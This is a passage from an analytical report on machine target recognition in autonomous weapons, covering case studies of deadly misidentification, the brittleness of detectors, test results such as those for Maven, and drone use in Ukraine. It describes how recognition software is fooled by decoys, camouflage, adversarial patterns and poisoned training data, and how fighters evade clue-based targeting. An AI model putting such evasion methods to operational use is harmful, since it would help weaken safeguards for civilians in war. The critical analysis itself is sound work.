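The closest thing to a test of this from the air is a Slovak study, *Design of a Security Concept Utilizing BVLOS Flights and YOLO-Based Object Detection* (Bacik, Hric and Perdukova, June 2025). The team found no verified collection of aerial images of armed people, so they used small drones to film actors with a gas gun. They trained a detector on about 500 images, and it reached a precision of 85.8% and a recall of 80.6%. These figures combine people and guns, and the detector's confidence scores were noticeably lower for guns. The drones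 flew only two to five metres above the ground, no higher than many security cameras.

Companies are already trying to detect guns from greater heights. Magill (2025), in *AI-Powered Drones Find Hidden Firearms*, reports that a subsidiary of the company ZeroEyes put its system on a tethered drone at a concert on a US Air Force base. But a vendor's demonstration does not establish an error rate. For now, the ground results show that software can recognise a gun in a clear, close picture, and a drone searching from 100 metres would probably do no better than those results.

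### The network that called armed people terrorists

A system can correctly detect an object and still draw the wrong conclusion about the person carrying or using it. *HMD Vision-based Teleoperating UGV and UAV for Hostile Environment using Deep Learning* (Sawarkar, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2016), for example, describes a remote-controlled robot, built in Mumbai, that sends video to its operator's virtual-reality headset. A neural network puts a red box around anyone with a gun, whom the system treats as a "probable terrorist", and a green box around anyone without one, whom it treats as a civilian. The number above the box is supposed to be the probability that the person is a terrorist.

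The network had been given images with and without firearms but no information about terrorism, so the number is at best the probability that the picture contains a gun. The network would mark an armed police officer with a red box and a bomber with explosives under his coat with a green one.

The network was also wrong 40% of the time on noisy video. A better network would put red boxes around armed people more reliably, but it would still put one around the officer. Sawarkar and colleagues acknowledged that their system could not tell an armed serviceman from an unknown armed person, and suggested adding that ability later. The robot was not an autonomous weapon because they left the final decision to the operator, but an operator who trusted the label could still make the same mistake.

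In June 2025, Okhiria, Jiya and Sintali's *Modelling of a Real-Time Aerial Surveillance System for Quadcopter Application* presented an object detector for a drone with three classes: "weapon", "suspect" and "bandit". Average precision was 100 for suspects and 81 for bandits. But the researchers collected the bandit pictures online and took the suspect pictures with their own camera, so the network may have partly learned to recognise where a picture came from. Being a bandit also depends on what someone has done, which a photograph of his face and clothes does not record.

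### Armed civilians and unarmed soldiers

Many people carry weapons in a war without being lawful targets. Police officers are generally civilians, unless the state has made them part of its armed forces or they take a direct part in hostilities. The same goes for guards at a bank or food warehouse. In parts of East Africa and the Sahel, herders carry assault rifles to protect their cattle from raiders.

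Medical staff may carry light personal weapons to defend themselves and their patients. Armed sentries may also legally guard a medical unit, and the unit keeps its protection if it contains rifles taken from the wounded and not yet handed in. If a drone spots a stack of rifles outside a field hospital, they might therefore be there legally.

A rifle is also poor evidence of which side a fighter is on. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers both use Kalashnikovs, and soldiers in many armies use captured weapons. Some of the most dangerous people on a battlefield carry no gun. An artillery observer may need only a radio, and a drone pilot holds a controller much like one for a video game. A soldier repairing a lorry is a lawful target even if his rifle is in the barracks.

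Suppose a valley where herders often go armed contains 100 fighters and 2,900 civilians:

| | Fighters | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a rifle | 80 | 290 |
| Not carrying a rifle | 20 | 2,610 |

The fighters are eight times as likely as the civilians to carry a rifle, so carrying one is evidence that a person is a fighter. Yet a perfect rifle detector would flag 370 people, and only 22% of them would be fighters. If the detector instead missed a tenth of the rifles and wrongly flagged 2% of unarmed people, it would flag about 386 people, of whom 19% would be fighters. Eliminating every recognition error would raise the share of fighters among those flagged by only three percentage points, because most of the mistakes come from treating armed people as fighters.

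In a trench that only soldiers enter, nearly everyone would be a fighter, with or without a rifle, so most of the evidence would come from the location.

### Carrying a weapon and using it

Civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, not by owning or carrying a gun. Using a weapon comes much closer to meeting that test than carrying one. A man walking along a road with a rifle on his back could be almost anyone, but if he fires at a passing patrol, his job and his reasons for owning the rifle hardly matter.

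Sensors can detect firing more directly than they can detect intent. A rifle shot produces a flash and a bang, and a bullet travelling faster than sound also makes a shock wave. Microphones can use the directions and arrival times of the two sounds to estimate where the shot came from. Artillery-locating radars track a shell in flight and calculate its path back to the gun. A shell heading for a friendly base is also strong evidence of the gun crew's allegiance, which a picture of the gun alone would not provide.

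Relying on possession alone is easiest to justify with heavy weapons. Herders have no use for a mortar, and guards rarely need a shoulder-launched anti-aircraft missile. If ten fighters in the valley had such launchers and only one civilian did, perhaps a scrap collector, someone carrying one would be 91% likely to be a fighter. The launcher is also a military objective, so whether it may be attacked does not depend on its owner's status in the same way, although the attacker must still consider any civilians nearby.

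A mortar firing at friendly troops combines both kinds of evidence, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for it. An autonomous weapon that attacked mortars only while they were firing would avoid most of the errors described so far, but it could still arrive too late. Mortar crews often move within minutes of firing, and the people there when the weapon arrives may be neighbours who have come to see what happened.

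Rifle fire is more ambiguous. People shoot at wolves and robbers, and in some places they shoot into the air at weddings. In July 2002 an American gunship killed dozens of people in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, many of them at a wedding party. Villagers said guests had been firing in celebration, while American investigators concluded that anti-aircraft guns had fired at the aircraft. Guns had evidently been fired on the ground, but the two sides never agreed on what kind or whether anyone had aimed at the Americans.

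### Three objects mistaken for weapons

On 12 July 2007 the crews of two American Apache helicopters fired on a group of men in Baghdad. They killed Namir Noor-Eldeen, a Reuters photographer, his colleague Saeed Chmagh and several other people. Noor-Eldeen had leaned round a corner with a long camera lens, which a crew member took for a rocket launcher. The US Army's investigation found that he looked like someone preparing to fire at American soldiers down the street, and that nothing he wore identified him as a journalist. It also reported that soldiers found weapons at the scene, including a rocket launcher, and concluded that the crews had followed their rules of engagement.

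People made this mistake, but software that combined clues could easily have made it too. The long object, the aiming stance, the armed men nearby and the American patrol within range all suggested a hostile target, but these clues were not independent. A photographer covering a battle is likely to stand near armed men and point a long lens at soldiers, which would innocently explain all four.

On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones hit three cars from the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, one after another, killing seven aid workers. The Israeli military's inquiry found that officers had earlier watched a gunman on top of an aid lorry and wrongly concluded that Hamas fighters were travelling in the cars. A drone operator also reported someone getting into a car with a gun, but the inquiry found that it was probably a bag. In the dark, the drone's camera did not show the charity's logos on the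 car roofs. The military called the strikes a grave mistake that broke its procedures, and dismissed two officers.

Even if the bag had been a rifle, it would not have shown that the passengers were fighters. Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, reviewed the strike for the Australian government and reported that armed guards hired locally for the convoy had made it look as if Hamas was present. Better recognition would have corrected the mistake about the bag, but the guards' guns could still have misled anyone who assumed that armed men must be Hamas. Software was not to blame for the misreading of the bag, or for a similar mistake in Kabul in 2021, when an American drone crew took water containers for explosives.

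The third case was a machine's error. On 20 October 2025 an Omnilert gun detector flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched him, and found only an empty crisp packet. The boy said he had been holding it with both hands and one finger out, so his pose as well as the packet may have contributed to the false detection.

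According to the school, the district's security staff had checked the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal did not realise the alert had been cancelled and contacted the school's police officer, who called for more police. Omnilert said its system had worked as intended by sending the image to people for rapid checking. This is a reasonable defence of the detector, though not of the arrangements around it. The defence would not apply to an autonomous weapon with the same detector, because nobody would check the image before the weapon fired.

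## How well machine recognition holds up in the field

The detector that misidentified a crisp packet as a gun was operating in a school, the kind of place it was built for, but an autonomous weapon may have to work in weather, smoke and terrain that were not in its training data, against people who are trying to fool it. Engineers call a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it later processes *distribution shift*, and it is a common reason why software with excellent test scores does badly in use.

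### Why a good test score may not last

A network learns by adjusting itself until its answers match the labels on its training images, and it can rely on any feature that improves the match, even an irrelevant one. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and two colleagues at the University of Washington demonstrated this by training a classifier on photographs in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. The classifier learned to detect snow. Testing it on more photographs chosen in the same way would not have exposed the fault, because detecting snow would still have produced the right answers. Similarly, a network trained on images that show tanks only on army training grounds might partly learn to recognise the training grounds.

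A recognition system's training examples also limit how fine its distinctions can be. Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) compares this with how children learn. A one-year-old thinks every van is a car and learns the difference only by seeing more examples.

War changes how vehicles look. Smoke and dust lower the contrast, snow covers outlines and markings, and trees or nets hide part of the vehicle. A burnt-out tank may still look like a working one from above, so a weapon might waste its attack on a wreck. Crews also modify their vehicles. In spring 2024 Russian crews began welding large metal sheds over their tanks to protect them against drones. From some angles these "turtle tanks", as soldiers nicknamed them, look more like barns than like any tank in a pre-war photograph.

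Recognising a vehicle's type doesn't show which side it belongs to, since Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks and BMP infantry carriers, and each has captured some of the other's. Crews paint large letters or crosses on their vehicles so that their own side will not shoot at them, but mud can cover these markings and an enemy can copy them.

A network's confidence often doesn't reflect any of this, because it typically depends only on the gaps between the raw scores. Suppose an ordinary lorry scores 12 for "lorry" and 8 for "tank". The network labels it a lorry with 98% confidence. A tank under a metal shed resembles nothing in the training images, so both its scores are low, say 5 for "lorry" and 1 for "tank". The gap is still four, so the network labels the tank a lorry, also with 98% confidence.

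### The American figures of 2021 and 2024

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021) describes a well-known case of misplaced confidence, based on remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force. In a test, an experimental target recognition program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second set of data, but was as confident as if it had been right 90% of the time.

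A fusion system that used those scores without correcting them would have overstated the evidence from each answer by a factor of 27, treating odds of three to one against as nine to one in favour.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, similarly told Defense One that software becomes brittle when too many of its training images come from one viewpoint. Makers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but filming Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle is much harder.

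This is a good illustration but weak evidence, because it rests on a general's rounded figures. He did not say how many images were used or give an exact score for the easier conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from his account which change lowered the accuracy. The 25% was a test result, although Air Force Times later described it as the program's accuracy "in real conditions", which makes it sound like a combat record.

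The first software from Maven, the American decision-support system, went to the Middle East in December 2017 to find objects in video from small reconnaissance drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that after a week of combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, an often-quoted figure.

In 2024 Bloomberg published less favourable figures for tanks. According to Nordot, soldiers using various kinds of imagery correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. Air Force Times describes the snow figure more broadly, as below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

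Maven did not necessarily get worse between 2017 and 2024, because finding a building in drone video and finding a tank in a mixture of imagery are different tasks. The later figures also seem to measure only how many tanks the software recognised, so a low score means many misses but doesn't show how often the software mistook something else for a tank. Those mistakes matter more to the people nearby. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 60% figure is best treated as a past result rather than an estimate of current performance.

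### A 2026 test on unfamiliar footage

Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) published the design of a more recent test in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. They tested whether freely available detectors could find people and vehicles in military footage without being trained on military data. The team came from the Dutch research institute TNO, several European arms companies and other research bodies. The test used 3,316 frames from 80 new videos. Drones filmed some of the videos at a French military site in mild, partly rainy weather, and ground cameras filmed the rest in snow near Kongsberg in Norway. The footage had never been public, so it could not have been in any detector's training data.

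The researchers ran eight families of detector in two versions. One version was unchanged, and they had retrained the other on VisDrone, a large collection of drone images of Chinese cities. These are the highest average precision scores in each setting:

| | Seen from the air | Seen from the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged detectors | 18.7 | 29.7 |
| Retrained on civilian drone images | 27.1 | 21.9 |

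Retraining improved the detectors' results on images taken from the air but worsened them on images taken from the ground. On small objects seen from the air, meaning those up to 32 by 32 pixels, every detector scored below 10 on a stricter measure that also rewards precisely drawn boxes. An adult filmed at 19 pixels per metre, as in the earlier example of a drone covering 100 metres of ground, would be well within that size limit. Large, clear pictures of people were much easier, and every detector that had not been retrained scored at least 58 on them.

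The scores exaggerate the problem somewhat because they penalised some detectors for leaving the gun barrel out of the box they drew around a tank. Liezenga and colleagues point out that a commander mostly cares that the software found the tank at all.

In another way, the test was very easy, because it had only two classes, "person" and "vehicle", and "vehicle" included both buses and battle tanks. The detectors had learned civilian categories, which the researchers merged, so a tank mistaken for a bus, a boat or (for some detectors) a hot-air balloon still counted as a correctly identified vehicle. The test did not measure whether the software could tell soldiers from civilians, and Liezenga and colleagues accept that a person would have to judge whether anything found this way was a threat.

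Snow may have mattered less than distance, since the unchanged detectors scored higher on the footage from snowy Norway. But all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the test cannot separate the two effects. It also doesn't show how well an army could do by training detectors on its own images. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data is still crucial and recommend that armed forces collect much more of it.

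### What military image collections label

Public collections of military images are small, and their labels describe types of object. *AutoDetect* (2025) used 1,456 images labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) used 18,421 frames from combat videos on Telegram, X and YouTube. Its classes are heavily armoured vehicles, lightly armoured or unarmoured vehicles, and trucks. A Russian T-72 and a Ukrainian one fall into the same class, so software trained on these labels would not be trained to tell them apart.

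People are a bigger problem, because training data can lack a civilian class. KIIT-MiTA, a collection of drone images, has seven classes, including soldier, tank and vehicle, according to *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026). All seven are military, so a network trained only on this collection could label a farmer "soldier" or overlook him, but it could not label him a civilian. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) found that the collection misses many real-world conditions. They extended their own work to thermal and night-time images, which helps with darkness but adds no civilians.

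Armies have secret data collections that may be far better than public ones, and the war in Ukraine is producing an enormous amount of drone footage. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train AI models on 500,000 hours of it. InternetUA adds that the footage is already labelled and covers varied weather and terrain.

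### What AI does on Ukrainian and Russian drones

"AI drone" can mean three very different things in this war.

| What the software does | Who identifies the target | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Steers towards an object that the operator has marked | The operator | Large scale |
| Highlights possible targets on the operator's screen | The operator, with the software's help | In use by Ukrainian forces |
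| Chooses the final target | The software | Tests and a few attacks |

Most of what has reached the front is in the first row. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that machine vision had been used on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. The operator marks an object on the screen, and the software finds the same patch of pixels in each new frame and steers towards it. This keeps the drone on course when jamming cuts the radio link. The software does not have to identify the patch as a tank or a tractor. If smoke briefly hides the target, the software can lock onto a neighbouring vehicle and the drone can hit that instead. Ukraine's official ban on AI in the last stage of an attack apparently covers the decision to strike, not this kind of steering.

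Radio Svoboda (2026) quotes praise for software that can put a square around a target a kilometre away, before the pilot has seen it. But Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of all targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it worked better in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open. Every Ukrainian drone company that Air Force Times spoke to left the final decision to an operator, and Matviyuk said his did so to protect civilians. These are statements by companies about their own products, but Matviyuk's estimate is more believable than most because it is unfavourable to what he sells.

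The third row includes the disputed Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar and the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. According to Meduza, the Russian drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, and one was unencrypted, so they could read its stored terrain images and the list of object types that the software could recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own civilian modules, which cost a few hundred dollars each.

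The missing antennas show only that nobody was steering, which is also true of many older missiles that fly to fixed coordinates. The list of object types is much better evidence that software was choosing targets, but that list comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an obvious interest in the case. The wreckage photographed for the newspaper came from other drones of the same kind.

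On their account, people sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and its software only had to pick out a propane tank when it arrived. Russian planners had chosen a place full of civilians, and a propane tank at a petrol station is normally a civilian object, so better recognition would have made the attack more accurate without making it more lawful.

Meduza reports that Russia has been testing such drones on Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. It also cites Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that Ukraine is testing software that selects its own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. DSnews (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's air force, Russian drones also use AI to plan routes and Ukraine uses it in automated gun turrets. Neither side has published error rates for any of these systems.

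### Decoys, camouflage and a cardboard box

In late 2020 American soldiers and marines tested a system that found targets in satellite images and passed them to a rocket launcher. According to C4ISRNET, its algorithm identified an inflatable tank in the open at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an exercise there that summer in which the target was a decommissioned tank, and soldiers confirmed the software's choice before the launcher received it. Both results were successes for an exercise, but in a war, firing at the inflatable tank would have wasted a rocket on a decoy.

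Decoys also fool people. In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, which Russian drone crews took for real ones. Ukrainian officials said the copies had drawn at least ten cruise missiles. A thermal camera can expose a cold wooden launcher and radar can expose one without metal, but makers can add heat and metal. A decoy that has to work against several sensors costs more, though usually far less than a missile.

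Camouflage mainly causes recognition software to miss real targets, but this can raise the share of attacks that hit civilians. Suppose a weapon's software recognises nine of ten tanks in an area and also wrongly matches ten civilian vehicles, so that 47% of its matches are tanks. If camouflage nets then cut the number of tanks it recognises to four, the ten false matches remain and the share falls to 29%. A weapon that searches until it finds a match, and attacks the best one, would be more likely to hit a civilian vehicle.

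Changes in appearance that would not fool a person can fool recognition software. Researchers have printed patterns that make some detectors overlook whoever is holding them, though a pattern that works on one network in a laboratory may fail on another outdoors. *AutoDetect* studies another kind of attack, in which someone tampers with training images so that the finished network makes a particular mistake. An army that gathers its training images from social media could be vulnerable to this, because an enemy can post there too. Fighters can also broadcast false signals, as the faked tracks of warships near Sevastopol showed.

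Fooling a person detector doesn't require knowledge of software, as a well-known test with marines showed. Paul Scharre, the defence analyst who advised URSA, describes the test in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. According to Business Insider's account of the story, DARPA engineers spent six days training a robot's person detector with a group of marines. The marines then put the robot in the middle of a roundabout, and eight of them tried to touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked up behind branches from a fir tree.

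The detector belonged to Squad X, a programme to help infantry notice what was around them, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. It was not a weapon, and its software was far less capable than today's models. A current model might well report a box with feet. But the marines had watched the training for six days and knew roughly what the detector had seen, and an enemy can learn the same by trial and error.

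A miss like this also endangers civilians. A weapon that is supposed to hold fire when it detects people near its target has to detect those who are crawling, lying under blankets or carrying a mattress on their heads. They may look as unlike the training images as a somersaulting marine, even though they are not trying to deceive anyone.

### When the enemy knows which clue the weapon uses

Once fighters know that a weapon uses a particular clue to identify them, they have a reason to stop showing it. Civilians usually do not know about the clue or cannot avoid showing it. As fighters stop showing it, the likelihood ratio (how much more often fighters show the clue than civilians do) falls, even if the sensor works as well as before.

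Fighters can avoid being identified by location if they leave the area the weapon searches or move next to a hospital that it has to avoid. They can disguise their behaviour by travelling singly, keeping to the speed of other traffic and following a drone's instructions to turn. They can conceal possession by keeping rifles in hidden stores and walking between them unarmed. Other clues are much harder to hide. An air-defence crew that never switches on its radar is safe from the Harpy but has difficulty guiding missiles, and a mortar crew that never fires is no threat. Clues that fighters can hide only by not fighting should therefore stay useful the longest, and a weapon that forces fighters to hide them has an effect even before it strikes.

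When a clue is easy to fake, fighters may fake it. The Protocol permits camouflage and decoys as ruses of war but prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. Some fighters do so anyway. On 29 March 2003, an Iraqi soldier posing as a taxi driver blew up his car near Najaf, killing four American soldiers. Two days later, American soldiers nearby fired on a van that had not stopped at a checkpoint and killed at least seven women and children. People made the decision to fire, and the bombing had given them a reason to fear civilian vehicles.

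Software could make the same adjustment across a whole front. Suppose 50 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles use a road. The civilian ones include ten old army lorries and 190 vans. At first 45 of the military vehicles are army lorries. The fighters then learn that drones attack army lorries, so they keep ten and move everything else into vans. The drones' designers respond by adding vans to the target profile. Assume that the software recognises every vehicle type perfectly:

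| Target profile | Military vehicles matched | Civilian vehicles matched | Share that are military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army lorries, before the switch | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| Army lorries, after the switch | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Army lorries and vans, after the switch | 50 | 200 | 20% |

The new profile again catches every military vehicle, but it also matches 20 times as many civilian vehicles as before. It might look like a success to anyone who counted only the military vehicles. The fighters who used the vans would share the blame for the danger, but the attacker would still have a duty to distinguish.

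This can happen even when fighters intend no deception. Russian troops in Ukraine have attacked on motorcycles and in ordinary cars, partly for speed and partly because they had lost so much armour. A network trained on footage of those attacks could learn to classify motorcycles as military equipment.

### What more sensors, caution and retraining can do

Engineers can reduce some of these problems by combining sensors, because several are harder to fool than one. Suppose a camera and a radar each recognise 60% of tanks and each wrongly match 20 of 1,000 civilian vehicles. If the weapon attacks only when both agree, and their errors are independent, the expected number of wrong matches drops from 20 to 0.4, but the weapon recognises only 36% of the tanks. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a tracked excavator with a long metal arm might fool both sensors. If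 half the vehicles that fool the camera also fool the radar, ten wrong matches remain.

The weapon can also hold fire when its confidence is low, but this works only if its confidence ratings are reliable, and in the Air Force test they were not. The program rated its confidence at about 90%, so a rule to hold fire below 85% would probably have let through many of the wrong answers. Designers can do better by having the software check whether a picture resembles its training images. In the example of the tank under a shed, both raw scores were far lower than for an ordinary lorry, and a rule that rejected low scores would have caught it. A blunter method is to forbid use in untested conditions, such as snow.

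Programming a weapon to hold fire when recognition is uncertain protects civilians only if commanders accept that some real targets will escape. An enemy who learns that the weapon ignores unfamiliar shapes will change how his vehicles look, and commanders will then be tempted to lower the level of confidence required to fire. Holding fire also suits a drone, which can fly past a lorry it cannot identify, better than a ship's gun, because the ship may be lost if the gun does not fire at a missile.

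Retraining is the best remedy for recognition errors caused by new equipment and bad weather. A network can learn to recognise turtle tanks from enough pictures, and half a million hours of footage probably contains many. According to InternetUA, the head of Enabled Intelligence stresses that the company's footage is real rather than simulated. Its value for telling people apart depends on what the labels record and how many civilians appear in it. Drone crews mostly film what they mean to attack, so their footage is likely to contain too few farmers, ambulances and ordinary vans.

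Retraining works less well when fighters imitate civilians. If they dress and travel exactly as civilians do, more pictures of them will not help the network tell the two apart. The designers would then need a different clue, such as where a van stops or what comes out of it, and the drone would have to watch for longer.

A retrained network also needs new tests, because it may have become worse at something it used to do well. In the European experiment, training on civilian drone images raised the best score on images taken from the air by about eight points but lowered the best score on images taken from the ground by about the same amount. An army that updates its drones every few weeks to keep up with the enemy would have to repeat the tests just as often, with footage of civilians as well as tanks.

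## Whether machines misidentify less often than people

An army that tests its drones on footage of tanks and civilians can't tell whether their error rate is good unless it knows how soldiers do on the same footage. No public trial has compared an autonomous weapon with soldiers in this way. The closest comparison measured only how many tanks soldiers and Maven, a decision aid, each recognised. The other evidence is indirect and comes mostly from strikes in which people made the final decision.

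### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would have machines and people judge the same scenes. A weapon that works only at sea will make fewer mistakes about civilians than a soldier at a city checkpoint, even if the soldier is better at identification. Both would also need the same information, or at least the information each would have in practice. A soldier can ask a local policeman who someone is, while a drone may be able to watch for longer.

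A fair comparison between people and machines must also match the consequences of error. If a trial ignores that soldiers risk their lives by waiting and robots don't, its error rates will partly measure each side's tolerance for risk.

Finally, comparing machines with people requires counting the strikes that would not have happened without the machine. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes a month and 10% hit the wrong people. If a machine cuts the error rate to 5% but finds so many targets that the army carries out 400 strikes a month, the number of wrong strikes rises from 10 to 20.

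### What the casualty records show about soldiers

Much of the public evidence on soldiers' mistakes comes from Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works largely for the US Navy. He and his colleagues first studied friendly fire, which caused 17% of American casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and later harm to civilians. By 2022 they had analysed about 2,000 incidents, including cases from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*).

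Lewis found that in about half of the cases where civilians died in Afghanistan, troops had mistaken them for lawful targets and attacked them. Commanders had assumed that the civilians died because they were near a lawful target. The figure applies only to Afghanistan, although writers sometimes apply it to all 2,000 incidents.

Location, behaviour and possession can all mislead soldiers, as in one of the examples in a CNA report by Lewis (2018). In May 2011, American soldiers at a post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge near a place from which fighters had attacked them before. One seemed to have a weapon on his back. The soldiers had come under attack every day for a week, and their commander approved fire in self-defence. The people were girls cutting grass for their animals with sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. One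 girl died and four were wounded.

In February 2010 a drone crew followed vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours, even as the vehicles drove away from the American troops they were supposedly about to attack. Analysts watching the same video reported children, but the drone crew didn't tell the troops, and the information never reached the people who decided to strike. Helicopters fired, causing 23 civilian casualties.

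These records don't give an error rate for soldiers. If misidentification causes half of civilian casualties, soldiers might be wrong in one attack in ten or one in a thousand, because the figure leaves out attacks on people they identified correctly.

Soldiers' record also depends on how their army works. From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan tracked civilian casualties, studied normal life in an area and planned operations so that troops faced fewer split-second decisions. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20% within a year and kept falling. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that the Pentagon later hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, then abolished the posts. A machine could therefore outperform soldiers in a trial only because their army had stopped trying to improve.

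### How Lewis thinks AI could help

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest starting with software that warns operators in four situations:

- people have moved into the target area;
- the scene has changed since planners estimated the likely harm to civilians;
- the vehicle under surveillance is no longer the one that analysts originally identified;
- a red cross or other protected symbol is visible.

The warning about a swapped vehicle would prevent misidentification most directly. Warnings about new arrivals and changed scenes would mainly protect civilians near a correctly identified target. Lewis and Ilachinski have no trial results of their own, but they note that Australian forces had already tested symbol recognition in the field.

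Another proposal is for software to support tactical patience, the soldiers' term for taking more time to check when the situation allows. In one case, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road, apparently to plant a bomb. Nothing forced the crew to fire at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the two were children. Software could prompt a pause like this whenever certain warning signs appeared. All of these proposals would help a person decide, so even if they worked well, they would not show that a weapon could safely decide alone.

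### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and scores of Afghans at Kabul airport. American forces then received intelligence warnings of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that three days after the bombing, analysts saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound. American drones tracked the car for eight hours.

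The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old who worked for an American food charity. *New York Times* reporters later found that he had spent the day picking up colleagues and a laptop on the way to work, visiting a police station to ask permission to hand out food, and filling containers with water at the office to take home.

| What the analysts saw | How they read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
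| A white Corolla | The car in the warning | A very common car in Kabul |
| A morning stop | A visit to an Islamic State compound | Apparently a stop on the way to work |
| A bag | A sign of an attack | A laptop bag |
| An erratic route | An attempt to avoid surveillance | Errands and lifts for colleagues |
| Large items, loaded with care | Explosives | Water containers |

Late in the afternoon, Ahmadi drove into the courtyard of his home, and a Reaper drone fired a Hellfire missile at the car. It killed ten people, seven of them under 18. The dead were Ahmadi, three of his children, a cousin and five younger children aged two to seven, whom CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, lists by name.

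The military announced that it had stopped an imminent attack on the airport, though its own analysts had reported within minutes of the strike that civilians might have been killed. On 17 September General Frank McKenzie, the head of Central Command, called the strike a mistake and said the dead had no link to Islamic State, the Washington Examiner reports. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, whose team interviewed 29 people, found no violation of the law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, meaning that the analysts saw what they expected to see.

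### Where a machine might have done better

Said thought the intelligence might well have been right. Janes reports that he told journalists the process probably broke down when analysts connected the intelligence to that particular house and car. Software could have done this step more carefully, but only if it had the right figures.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kabul has 20,000 innocent white Corollas and one that belongs to a bomber, who is certain to visit the compound. Half of bombers and a fifth of other drivers take an erratic route. Nine in ten bombers and one in ten others load large containers. The result then depends mostly on how many innocent drivers stop at the compound:

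| Chance that the car is the bomber's | If 1 in 500 innocent Corollas stops there | If 1 in 50,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| After the stop | 2.4% | 71% |
| After the route | 5.9% | 86% |
| After the containers | 36% | 98% |

With the first figure, the software would rate the car as probably innocent. But people would have to supply that figure, and analysts convinced that the house belonged to Islamic State would have chosen something closer to the second. The software would then have given a 98% probability that they were right. Even the 36% is too high if the route and the containers are not independent clues, as when someone is running errands for a charity.

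A loss table could have made things worse. With crowds waiting at the airport, commanders would have assigned a very high loss to sparing a bomber, and software might have recommended an attack at a 36% probability that the target was one.

A machine would probably have done no better than the analysts at judging what the containers held. It would have had the same camera images, which could show the containers' shape and how people handled them but not what was inside.

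A machine's clearest advantage would have been tracking where Ahmadi went. Lewis and Ilachinski note that he reportedly stopped at his charity's office, and that the US military had no process for recording visits to places that suggest someone is *not* a threat. Software could compare every stop with a map of aid organisations, clinics and schools. But someone would have to draw up the map and decide how much weight to give such a visit, and a human analyst could have used the same map.

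RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) points out that the military mistook an aid worker for a fighter and, in a separate error, failed to see children who were outside the drone's video frame. Said told reporters that a child did appear on video about two minutes before the launch, but only someone looking for a child would have noticed. A person detector runs continuously, so it might well have detected the child, and an automatic rule could then have delayed the missile. That might have saved the children, but Ahmadi would still have been a target.

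### Somalia before and after Maven

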